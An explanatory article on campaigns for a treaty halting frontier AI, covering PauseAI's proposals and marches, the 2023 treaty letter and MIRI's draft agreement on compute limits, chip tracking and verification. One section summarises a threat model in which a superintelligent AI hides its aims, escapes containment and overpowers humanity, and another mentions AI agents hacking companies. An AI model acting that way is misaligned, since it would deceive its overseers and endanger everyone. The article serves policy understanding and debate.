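# Campaigns for an international treaty to halt frontier AI: PauseAI, the 2023 treaty letter and MIRI's draft agreement

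## The 2023 treaty letter and PauseAI's demands

Since 2023, activists, researchers and nonprofits have asked governments to negotiate a binding international agreement that would stop or limit the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Today these models come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the campaigners worry less about current models than about artificial superintelligence (ASI) that may follow them, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, and that a company that built one anyway could cause human extinction.

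The campaigns' demands vary in strength. A pause ends once certain conditions hold, a halt stops further gains in capability for as long as necessary, and a ban prohibits a kind of system outright.

Most of the detailed proposals limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates this by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, and then by six. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Compute is a measurable quantity for a treaty to limit, because developers can calculate it before training starts and need many thousands of specialised chips to reach the highest values. However,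 it is only a rough proxy for danger, and researchers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute (algorithmic progress), so a fixed cap allows more capable models every year.

### Why campaigners want a treaty

PauseAI, the largest of the protest groups, argues in its *Theory of Change* that the first company to build a new AI stands to make a great deal of money and the first country stands to gain a great deal of power. It therefore expects no company or country to stop alone, and concludes that the pause has to be international.

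The first big public appeal was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published in March 2023. It asked AI laboratories only to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but proposed no policy. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

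### The treaty letter of October 2023

The letter calling on states to agree an AI safety treaty came out at the end of October 2023, just before the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. Tolga Bilge, a British forecaster and mathematics student at the University of Bergen, led the effort with a small team that included the forecaster Eli Lifland and Siméon Campos, co-founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI. According to the press release *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (PR Newswire, 2023), the signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, and Yi Zeng, a Chinese specialist in AI governance who had recently briefed the UN Security Council. Gary Marcus, Max Tegmark and Bart Selman also signed, as did two people with ties to AI companies: Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google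 DeepMind, and Luke Muehlhauser, then a member of Anthropic's board.

The signatories wanted a treaty that would prevent an unchecked escalation of AI capabilities and still preserve the benefits. They proposed four components:

- Thresholds, valid worldwide, on the compute that anyone may use to train a model, with a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improve.
- A joint safety laboratory on the pattern of CERN, the European particle-physics centre, where countries would pool money and expertise.
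- Access for everyone to models whose capabilities stay within estimated safe limits, through an interface that lets people use a model without holding a copy of it.
- A commission to monitor compliance.

The third item, which the press release leaves out, is meant to weaken the motive for racing, since a country that can already use good AI has less reason to build its own. The falling threshold in the first item addresses the problem of algorithmic progress, at least in theory, but the letter gave no figure for the threshold or its rate of decline. The letter asked the summit to set up a working group to draft a blueprint.

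The signatories also did not all want the same thing. In a statement accompanying his signature, Bengio asked governments to agree that systems beyond some level of computational capability "should be demonstrably safe". That requires developers to prove safety, whereas a compute threshold stops them regardless of proof. The two approaches have much the same effect as long as nobody can prove safety, but their effects differ once somebody plausibly claims to have done so.

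Within weeks, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had turned the idea of a compute threshold into a draft treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists their draft alongside PauseAI's proposal in a review of the field. The draft would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, about three times the training compute of GPT-3. States would have to regulate systems between 10^21 FLOP and that threshold, and would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after two countries had ratified it, and any party could withdraw with six months' notice.

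### PauseAI and its strategy

According to Longterm Wiki, Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Maxime Fournes is now its chief executive. PauseAI is a federation of national chapters and local groups, and a small central organisation, PauseAI Global, gives new chapters their initial funding and coordinates campaigns. PauseAI US is fully independent of the federation and works with the other chapters only informally.

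A commenter on the fundraising post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* noted that local chapters mostly run themselves. PauseAI UK, which organized the largest marches, costs about £100,000 a year. In 2026 it had to start raising that money itself because PauseAI Global could fund it only until the end of June.

PauseAI describes two ways to reach a pause. One is a treaty, which a few countries would start, probably at a summit, and others would join. Its precedents are the treaties against blinding laser weapons and against CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. These show that states can agree to give up a technology, but they are a weaker guide to AI. PauseAI itself says the difficulty is how much money and power the winner of the AI race would get, and neither blinding lasers nor CFCs offered anything comparable.

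The other route is through the chip industry and does not require a general agreement. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips that developers use for training, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that if any one of these firms stopped, the whole industry would have to stop, so campaigners can lobby the firms and the few governments with power over them. The group acted on this in December 2025 with a protest in Amsterdam. Its listing for the protest names ASML and the Dutch government as the targets.

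PauseAI sees a lack of urgency as a bigger obstacle than any shortage of worried experts or public support. It thinks people, including politicians, find it hard to feel how bad things could get. It therefore holds protests, which recruit members and draw press coverage even when they are small, and its volunteers lobby their representatives by writing to them, meeting them and staying in touch.

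### What PauseAI wants in the treaty

PauseAI has published several versions of its proposal. The October 2024 version (PauseAI, 2024) asked for a treaty that all UN member states would sign. The treaty would create an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Developers would need the agency's approval before training a model above a certain size and again before releasing one. Approval for release would depend on tests in which independent experts try to elicit dangerous behaviour from the model.

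Beyond this licensing, the 2024 text set a line that no general-purpose system could cross unless its safety was certain. A model crossed the line if it met any one of three criteria:

- more than 10^12 parameters;
- more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, about thirty times GPT-3's;
- expected capabilities above those of GPT-4.

The rule would not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for cancer diagnosis. PauseAI did not define what would count as a guarantee of safety. No developer can yet guarantee the safety of the systems the rule would cover, so the condition would effectively ban them for now.

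PauseAI's licensing requirement would cover much smaller models than its prohibition. PauseAI gives one billion parameters, a thousandth of the upper limit, as an example of the size at which developers would need approval for training. Models that small run on a phone, and university groups train them. The licensing agency would spend most of its time on work that nobody considers dangerous, unless it approved nearly all of it with little review.

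The next version, PauseAI (2025), dates from February of that year and made two substantive changes. The first was to remove the reference to GPT-4 and instead use an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and university subjects. OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4, so the level barely moved, but regulators could now measure it without reference to one company's product. The parameter and compute limits stayed the same. Over time, a fixed score is by far the strictest of the three criteria, because algorithmic progress lets smaller and cheaper models reach it every year.

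The second change was in how PauseAI proposed to get a treaty. Three AI summits had taken place by then, and PauseAI judged that none had produced anything legally binding. It dropped the line about all UN members signing and asked for a new kind of negotiation that would be fast, include both the United States and China, and prevent any single country from vetoing the result. It still wanted "buy-in from all countries", which is hard to reconcile with speed. The Miotti and Wasil draft takes an easier course, since two states can begin and others can join later.

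By April 2026 the agency was called the AI Safety Agency, and PauseAI (2026) had added a different kind of veto. A large enough coalition of countries could block the deployment of a superhuman AI system, even a safe one, and could object to the instructions or values its makers had given it. PauseAI UK says the veto would give bargaining power to countries that fear they will see none of the benefits, and would let democracies stop an authoritarian state from turning such a system on its own people. It also says the agency would control any superhuman AI before deployment and could use it to enforce the agreement. This would give one international body an extraordinary amount of power, and the coalition veto is the main check PauseAI offers.

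PauseAI's documents set different conditions for ending the pause. Under the proposals of 2024 and 2025, it would last until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. If the problem of aligning AI with human aims turns out to have no solution, nobody should ever train them. The federation's charter of March 2026 (PauseAI, 2026) calls for a pause until binding international safety standards are in place, and adds that the group does not want AI development to stop permanently. The charter's condition could be met much sooner, because governments could in principle write binding standards within a few years, while a solution to the alignment problem might take decades or never come.

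PauseAI concedes that compute limits will become harder to enforce. They are easy to enforce while training a large model costs millions of dollars, but better hardware and algorithms reduce that cost exponentially. PauseAI expects that a few thousand dollars, and perhaps an ordinary home computer, will eventually be enough to train a potentially superintelligent system. For the long term, it therefore wants governments to consider two further limits.

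One limit is on publishing algorithms that make training or running models much more efficient, such as the Transformer, the 2017 network design that underlies almost all recent progress. In 2024 and 2025 PauseAI suggested that states could suppress such research with the means they use against illegal pornography. In 2026 it pointed to biosecurity, where it thinks limits on publishing dangerous research have worked quite well. The other limit is on computing hardware, including lithography, chip design, and newer approaches such as photonic and quantum computing.

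These measures would affect far more people than the compute cap, which would bind only a handful of companies with enormous data centres. Limits on publication would bind every researcher in the field, and limits on chips would affect every industry that buys computers. PauseAI only asks governments to "consider" these measures, but its argument about falling costs implies that the cap would not work for long without them or something similar.

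PauseAI's British chapter defers to other organisations for precise treaty language, above all the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a halt that could last decades.

### The protests

PauseAI's first protests in May 2023 were tiny. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, says that only he and the organiser attended the first British one, outside Google DeepMind's London office. That July the group asked the UN Security Council for a global pause on the largest training runs, and in November it protested outside Bletchley Park during the safety summit. On 23 February 2026 it called supporters to the European Parliament in Brussels to demand that the EU open negotiations for a global treaty.

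The first sizeable march took place in London five days later, on 28 February. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people, who walked from OpenAI's office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. PauseAI called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. A coalition that included Pull the Plug organised the march. Pull the Plug campaigns against the harms of AI products already on the market, and people with that concern had often regarded talk of extinction as a distraction.

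In the United States a separate group, Stop the AI Race, protested in San Francisco in March and July. It then joined Pause IA, the French chapter, in calling a march through Paris for 14 November, four days before President Trump was due in China for a summit with Xi Jinping. *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, gives a route from near the US embassy past the Chinese embassy to the Trocadéro. The organisers demanded that the two presidents agree to stop the AI arms race, and planned marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington for the same day. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, also reported the plan a week ahead. Both sources were published before the march, so they don't confirm that it took place or how many people attended.

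The largest London march took place a week after the Paris date. Nearly 1,000 people, most of them young, marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November to ask for a treaty that would temporarily stop the training of the most advanced models, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Mills (2026) gives about the same number in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

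PauseAI UK said earlier in 2026 that attendance at its protests was doubling roughly every seven months. Attendance at the two London marches suggests a doubling time of about five months, though two data points are too few to establish a trend. The group has also described what success might look like, with a million people marching in Westminster and the prime minister then committing to open negotiations. Growing from 1,000 marchers to a million would take about ten doublings, or nearly six years at the slower rate and a little over four at the faster one, which is a long time for people who think superhuman AI is close.

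PauseAI UK does not expect steady growth alone to be enough. In its scenario, a serious but survivable AI disaster brings out large crowds. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in September 2026. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days of news about AI agents that had hacked companies and a widely reported warning of a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade. Alarm brought people in quickly, but signing up takes little effort, and a march two months later drew about 1,000 people, only a few per cent of the number who had signed up.

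### A promise to pause if everyone else does

PauseAI wants an agreement between states, but in February the marchers addressed their demand to company heads. The announcement, *March Against the Machines*, called on the chief executive of every AI company to support a pause "in principle". Each would publicly declare that the company would back a pause if every other developer paused at the same time and independent auditors monitored both companies and countries. PauseAI counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as the first to agree, based on an interview with the journalist Emily Chang, and turned its attention to OpenAI and Anthropic.

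A chief executive who makes this promise gives up nothing until all the rivals stop too. PauseAI calls the promise a first step. It thinks that very few people like the race and that those in it continue because they cannot trust the others to stop. If that is right, each public promise makes the next one easier, and once all the leading companies have made it, no government can object that its own industry would never accept a treaty.

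But a company might prefer to continue after everyone else had stopped, since being alone at the frontier would be a greater advantage than ever. The promise would then do little without inspection and penalties to enforce it. PauseAI included the auditors in its demand, so it does not seem to be relying on goodwill. The drawback is that a chief executive can sign up and then truthfully say that the conditions do not yet exist.

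### Later statements

Later appeals drew far more people, mostly by asking for something less specific. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can keep it safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) highlights signatories ranging from Hinton, a pioneer of the field, to Steve Bannon. More than 1,000 experts and public figures had signed when The Decoder published *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. In a comment released with the statement, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that it was not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense. PauseAI later joined trade unions and religious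 groups in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which repeats the prohibition and both conditions.

On 29 September 2026 more than 60 civil society organisations and experts went further than PauseAI by demanding an immediate stop to the sale and financing of frontier models as well as their development (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Their statement, reprinted in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), also demands the start of talks on a binding agreement. The moratorium would end once five conditions were met, including independent certification, legal liability for executives, and a prohibition on AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it. The signatories work mostly on digital, labour and human rights, and they give fraud, surveillance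 and lost entry-level jobs as reasons alongside extinction.

The Team Human statement, from the autumn of 2026, has the widest reach and the mildest wording. In *#TeamHuman*, YouTube creators including Mark Rober and Kurzgesagt, with more than 300 million subscribers between them, ask for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The campaign's plan is more specific. Governments would track and guard the specialised chips, and the United States, China and other major nations would slow down together under a watchdog like the IAEA. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

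## Yudkowsky and Soares's ban and MIRI's draft agreement

The public statements ask governments to stop superintelligence but leave open how they would do it. MIRI has written the most detailed proposal, a few years after it seemed to have given up. On 1 April 2022 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that its new strategy was "death with dignity", as Kraus recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international ban on ASI. A draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, went online with the book. Two months later MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the draft agreement, a revised and fuller version of that treaty.

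### The argument for a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that ASI built with anything like today's techniques and today's understanding would kill everyone. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, took the book apart the way safety engineers examine the case for running a reactor. In their reconstruction the central claim needs four others, all of which must hold:

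- Developers can reach ASI with current methods, because capability keeps growing with compute and data and nothing blocks the way.
- The resulting system will not share human aims. Training adjusts billions of numbers that nobody can read, so developers can neither specify a goal nor check which one they got. Almost any goal gives a system reason to seek power, and one that is merely indifferent to people could still kill them.
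- Such a system could escape containment and overpower humanity.
- The first failure is final, and a capable system would hide its aims until it was too late to stop it.

Someone who gives each of the four claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives all four together a chance of about 41%. That is far from the certainty in the book's title, but MIRI argues that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and about 56% on each claim is enough to reach 10%. By May 2026 MIRI had also softened its wording. Its *Summary* of the agreement calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome".

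The case for a global ban rests on two further premises. The first is that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, because developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The second is that a system built anywhere threatens everyone. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between only the United States and China might last a couple of years.

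Barrett and colleagues point out that a government deciding whether to sign must also be convinced of two more claims, which the book argues far less fully: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that it must come now. MIRI's November report covers both in more depth, and its case for acting now is the stronger of the two. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Delay also gives chips time to spread and states time to build secret data centres. Barrett and colleagues note that a country can sign later, just as it can sign and then withdraw. But if the point of no return is real and can't be seen, countries could lose the chance to sign later without anyone noticing.

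The claim that a treaty is the best remedy remains weaker. MIRI rejects licensing as a substitute because regulators don't know how to align ASI either. This is a good reason not to license ASI, but it doesn't show that a ban would hold. A 10% risk justifies a treaty only if the treaty removes much of that risk with tolerable downsides, so the case for a treaty depends heavily on how the proposed system would run. Barrett and colleagues add that the book's framing leaves out what a country could do by itself, and training methods that might prove safer than current ones.

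### The compute limits

Article I of the draft agreement commits each party not to build ASI, to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from building it, and to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against anyone building it elsewhere. Article II defines ASI as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the working rules limit training compute.

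| Training run | Rule | Models for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP (below the Monitored Threshold) | No report or approval | About a week's work for 16 H100 chips |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | GPT-3, about 3 × 10^23 |
| Above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) | Prohibited | DeepSeek-V3, 3 × 10^24; DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10^24; gpt-oss-120B, about 5 × 10^24; GPT-4, above 10^25 |
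| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | Applies whatever the model's original size |

The Strict Threshold is a tenth of PauseAI's compute limit. MIRI calls its numbers best guesses. It set this one slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, to leave room for algorithmic progress. That room is small, because if algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, the rate MIRI takes from past trends, one year of research would let a training run at 10^24 FLOP match DeepSeek-V3.

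The limit on further training applies to models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP and released the weights (the trained parameters) of many of them for anyone to download. Governments cannot take those weights back, but they can try to prevent large modifications. People could therefore keep using the strongest models that existed when the agreement took effect.

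Article II also presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build ASI, whatever the model is for. The parties therefore do not have to argue about motives. However, an oversized training run for a translation model could expose a country to Protective Actions under Article XII, which range from sabotage to military strikes.

### Chips

Compute limits do little if people can train in secret, so Article V requires every covered chip cluster to be in a declared and monitored facility. A covered cluster is any connected or co-located set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. A well-funded university laboratory has roughly that many, according to MIRI, and the threshold is twice the number that Yudkowsky and Soares called clearly safe in the book.

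The cluster limit affects how quickly someone could secretly cross the training limits. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. An undeclared cluster of this size would reach the Monitored Threshold in 7.3 days but would take two years to reach the Strict Threshold.

Each party would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Private companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

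Article VI extends the tracking to new chips, starting at the factory. Parties could normally buy chips from one another and outsiders would normally be refused, which gives states a reason to join. The rules for chip-making equipment are stricter because a country could join, build factories and then leave. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, complicates the agreement because many states do not recognise it. MIRI suggests copying the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities, although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

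Under Article VII, owners could keep using monitored chips to run existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one. They could use cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training needs far more bandwidth than running a model. Chips they could not verify would have to stay off.

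This arrangement assumes that running existing models is fairly harmless. In August 2025, MIRI thought the models available then were not obviously capable of substantially advancing ASI research. AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so an agreement signed today would probably need to control some uses of existing models too.

### Research and inspections

Article VIII also restricts research, to slow algorithmic progress. It covers research on methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or greatly cut the compute it needs, on spreading training across many sites in ways that evade monitoring, and on better AI chips. The Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would coordinate the system, would classify such work as controlled or banned. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications such as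 drug discovery would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

Article IX provides for interviews with researchers, monitoring of their employment and auditors inside high-risk organisations to check compliance. MIRI thinks this is feasible because few people would need to be watched. It counted 2,708 contributors credited on six companies' model releases and guessed that the top companies have about 5,000 in total, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. The pool is much larger if inspectors also have to watch people who might work on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and MIRI estimates that millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge.

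Article X relies heavily on national intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Parties would have to protect informants from retaliation and offer them asylum, and confidentiality contracts could not stop them from speaking. Parties could also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have 24 hours to grant access and would have a say in who the inspectors were. No country would face more than 20 such visits a year.

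### A medical model under the agreement

Suppose a laboratory in Spain wants to train a medical model at 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the Strict Threshold. Training would take a year on sixteen H100s, so the laboratory rents 1,000 of them in a declared data centre, where the run should take about six days.

The cheapest way to make a medical model is often to train a good general model further, but the draft agreement caps further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP. The laboratory would therefore have to do most of the training from scratch, and under Article II's definitions, its later fine-tuning of its own model would also have to stay under 10^23 FLOP.

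The Spanish government would then report the run to the Coalition Technical Body and submit all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. The data may include patient records, so the body's staff would examine them under supervision, with a log of who saw what. Small changes to the training procedure would also need approval in advance.

Next, American and Chinese inspectors visit the data centre. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, so a new training method invented by the laboratory could lead them to reject the application. The draft sets no deadline for their answer. The Coalition Technical Body could grant medical technology a presumption of approval, or even exempt it from the Strict Threshold, but the United States or China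 could veto either measure.

During training, the Coalition Technical Body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can halt the run if it sees worrying capabilities. Under Article XIII it can also test the finished model. Unlike PauseAI's 2024 proposal, the draft agreement would not require the laboratory to get a separate licence to release the model. For a six-day training run, most of the delay would come from the paperwork and the visit. A hospital project could probably tolerate that delay. The laboratory might object more to the Coalition Technical Body sharing information about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments.

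### Why the United States and China are in charge

Under the September draft treaty, the laboratory's government would instead have reported to an International Superintelligence Agency. The run could have gone ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days, though the agency could have extended its review. All parties would have met at least once a year, with one vote each. They would have elected ten members of a 15-member council, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have held the other seats. Most council decisions would have needed a simple majority.

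The draft agreement replaces this with an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. Each can veto anything the Coalition Technical Body does. MIRI's reasons for the change are that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a small council can respond faster when the technology changes. MIRI also expects each country to insist on checking the other's compliance itself, so the Coalition Technical Body would pass everything it learns to both.

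The November text is more realistic, but it has drawbacks. Under the September text, a majority of the council could order a challenge inspection in any country, whereas the November text lets either power block an inspection of its own territory. The other would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on routine monitoring of its rival's declared facilities. The change is even greater for other countries. The two council members can amend the agreement by themselves, and their amendments bind all parties, while the other parties can only make recommendations. Under the September text, an objection from any party would have blocked an amendment.

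The list of approved techniques is also new, and MIRI wants it partly to help detect restricted research. If inspectors find an unfamiliar algorithm in a declared run, somebody has probably been doing such research. In other respects, the November text is more permissive than the September draft treaty, which restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning and any improvement in the efficiency of frontier methods. The September draft also provided for monitoring researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs.

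MIRI presented a shorter version at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and the proceedings came out in July. This version makes no substantive changes. It keeps the compute limits, the two-member council and the conditions for ending the halt, and refers readers to the full report for the agreement's articles.

### The path to adoption

The notes to the September draft treaty advise against smaller first steps because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". The November report, by contrast, sketches a staged path, which MIRI describes as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

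It would start with a joint American and Chinese declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries would begin tracking chips and researching verification. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems once a year, and warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after these steps, and the full agreement would follow.

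None of these stages has a date. MIRI notes that the START treaty on nuclear arsenals took nine years of intermittent negotiation, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that the halt must come early. In its May 2026 summary, MIRI suggests that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could speed up the process.

### Leaving the agreement and ending the halt

Under Article XV, a country could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. MIRI says these terms go beyond anything it readily found in earlier treaties. They might deter a small state, but it's much harder to see who would make the United States or China hand over its data centres.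 MIRI notes that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. It mentions stronger measures, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips, but leaves them out of the draft.

The halt has no fixed end, and review conferences would take place every three years. MIRI suggests several conditions for lifting it:

- a strong alignment research field that has solved problems successfully for years
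- an established consensus that its methods would work on ASI
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a single, globally monitored project to develop AI further with due caution.

Governments might also want answers on unemployment and the concentration of power. MIRI thinks a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so it plans for decades. It doubts that AI could shorten the pause by doing the alignment research, since a system good enough to solve the problem might already be dangerous.

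The first condition is awkward because researchers would have to build their record mostly on existing models and small new ones, while the methods would eventually have to work on far more capable systems. Article IV lets the Coalition Technical Body exempt safety evaluations from the training limits, but MIRI does not say how far above those limits researchers could go.

None of these conditions appears in the articles. Legally, the halt would end when the United States and China agreed to amend the agreement or raise the limits. Either country could keep the halt in force after most scientists thought it safe to proceed, and the two together could lift it before then.

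## Could a halt be verified, and for how long?

Neither the United States nor China is likely to keep to a halt unless it can check that the other is doing the same. Supporters of a treaty think such checks are possible because frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips, which come from a few factories and use enough electricity to be noticed. Doubters expect secret projects to make do with chips that inspectors miss, and expect better methods to keep reducing the number of chips such a project needs. Much of the dispute is therefore about how long inspections would remain effective.

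### Finding the chips

AI progress depends on chips, data and algorithms. People can copy data and algorithms without anyone noticing, so plans for a halt start with chips. PauseAI had already pointed to Nvidia, TSMC and ASML as bottlenecks. MIRI adds that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three factories can run. It also says that two or three companies dominate the fast memory these chips need. Inspectors could count AI chips as they leave the factory and distinguish them from phone chips by their memory and specialised circuits. China's emerging chip industry complicates this, because inspectors would also need access to its factories.

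Some plans would track only new chips, on the grounds that production is growing so fast that existing chips will soon be a small share of the total. MIRI objects that a secret project needs a certain number of chips, whatever their share of the world's total. It estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. With 1,000 chips, one per cent of the lower figure, a project could reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in just over three weeks, using 16-bit arithmetic at half the peak rate. Voluntary registration would not help much, because each power would assume that the other was hiding chips. Remote monitoring is too immature to rely on, so inspectors have to visit the chips and therefore need to know where they are.

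The largest sites are easy to find because they use so much electricity. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before counting cooling. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies can probably locate clusters down to about 10,000 H100s. It is unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expects finding those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. For smaller clusters, governments would have to rely on mandatory reporting, sales records, interviews and informants.

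The draft sets a 120-day deadline for registering clusters, but an appendix has a looser schedule. It allows clusters of 100 chips until day 100 and clusters of 16 until the second year, which is roughly how long each would need to reach the Strict Threshold with 8-bit arithmetic. That schedule makes sense only if the compute needed for a dangerous model stays the same in the meantime.

### What better methods do to the limits

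Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, perform about 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second at half their peak 16-bit rate. They need about 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. Both times are twice MIRI's, which assume 8-bit arithmetic. Four years is a long time to keep a training run secret, so at first the cluster limit would make the training limit hard to break in secret.

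Algorithmic progress undoes this. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, the same sixteen chips can do much more within a few years:

| Years of progress | Compute needed to match a 10^24 FLOP run today | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 8 weeks |
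| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 18 days |

Shortly after the fourth year, the compute needed to match today's prohibited models drops below 10^22 FLOP, and developers could do so without reporting the run. To keep the original level of protection, inspectors would have to look for clusters of about five H100s after one year and two H100s after two years. Like PauseAI, MIRI expects the problem to reach home computers eventually, and considers monitoring them morally undesirable even if it were possible.

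Progress can also come in jumps. The Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A similar discovery during a halt could give inspectors little warning. But the threefold rate comes from an industry with rapidly growing budgets and few restrictions. A halt would probably slow it even without a ban on research, because companies could no longer use new methods to train bigger models.

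### Restricting research

MIRI concludes that governments have to restrict research as well as chips, although it calls such restrictions "normally a bad idea". Without them, a halt could not last nearly as long as the decades MIRI plans for.

How much the restrictions would help depends on how many people ignored them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, which is a big assumption, at 10% of the effort the compute requirement would fall by about a tenth each year. The ninefold reduction that now takes two years would take twenty. But progress might slow less than that, because the few people still working might be unusually capable and AI systems could do some of their work.

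A more basic objection is that nobody has a good definition of the research to ban. The draft is meant to separate general-purpose methods from specific applications, but a better way of filtering data or a faster training procedure, developed for a medical model, may work just as well on a general one. Officials would have to predict a project's consequences before anyone had done it, which Scher admits is inherently difficult. A definition narrow enough to leave out ordinary computer science would let much of the progress continue. Scher leaves open which research to ban and examines only how to detect violations.

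The precedents are mixed. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it. But a bomb design is of little use without uranium or plutonium, whereas a training method needs only chips and data. Controls on cryptography are a closer comparison because cryptography is also mostly software. MIRI notes that the United States used arms export rules to hold back the private development and use of cryptography until 1996.

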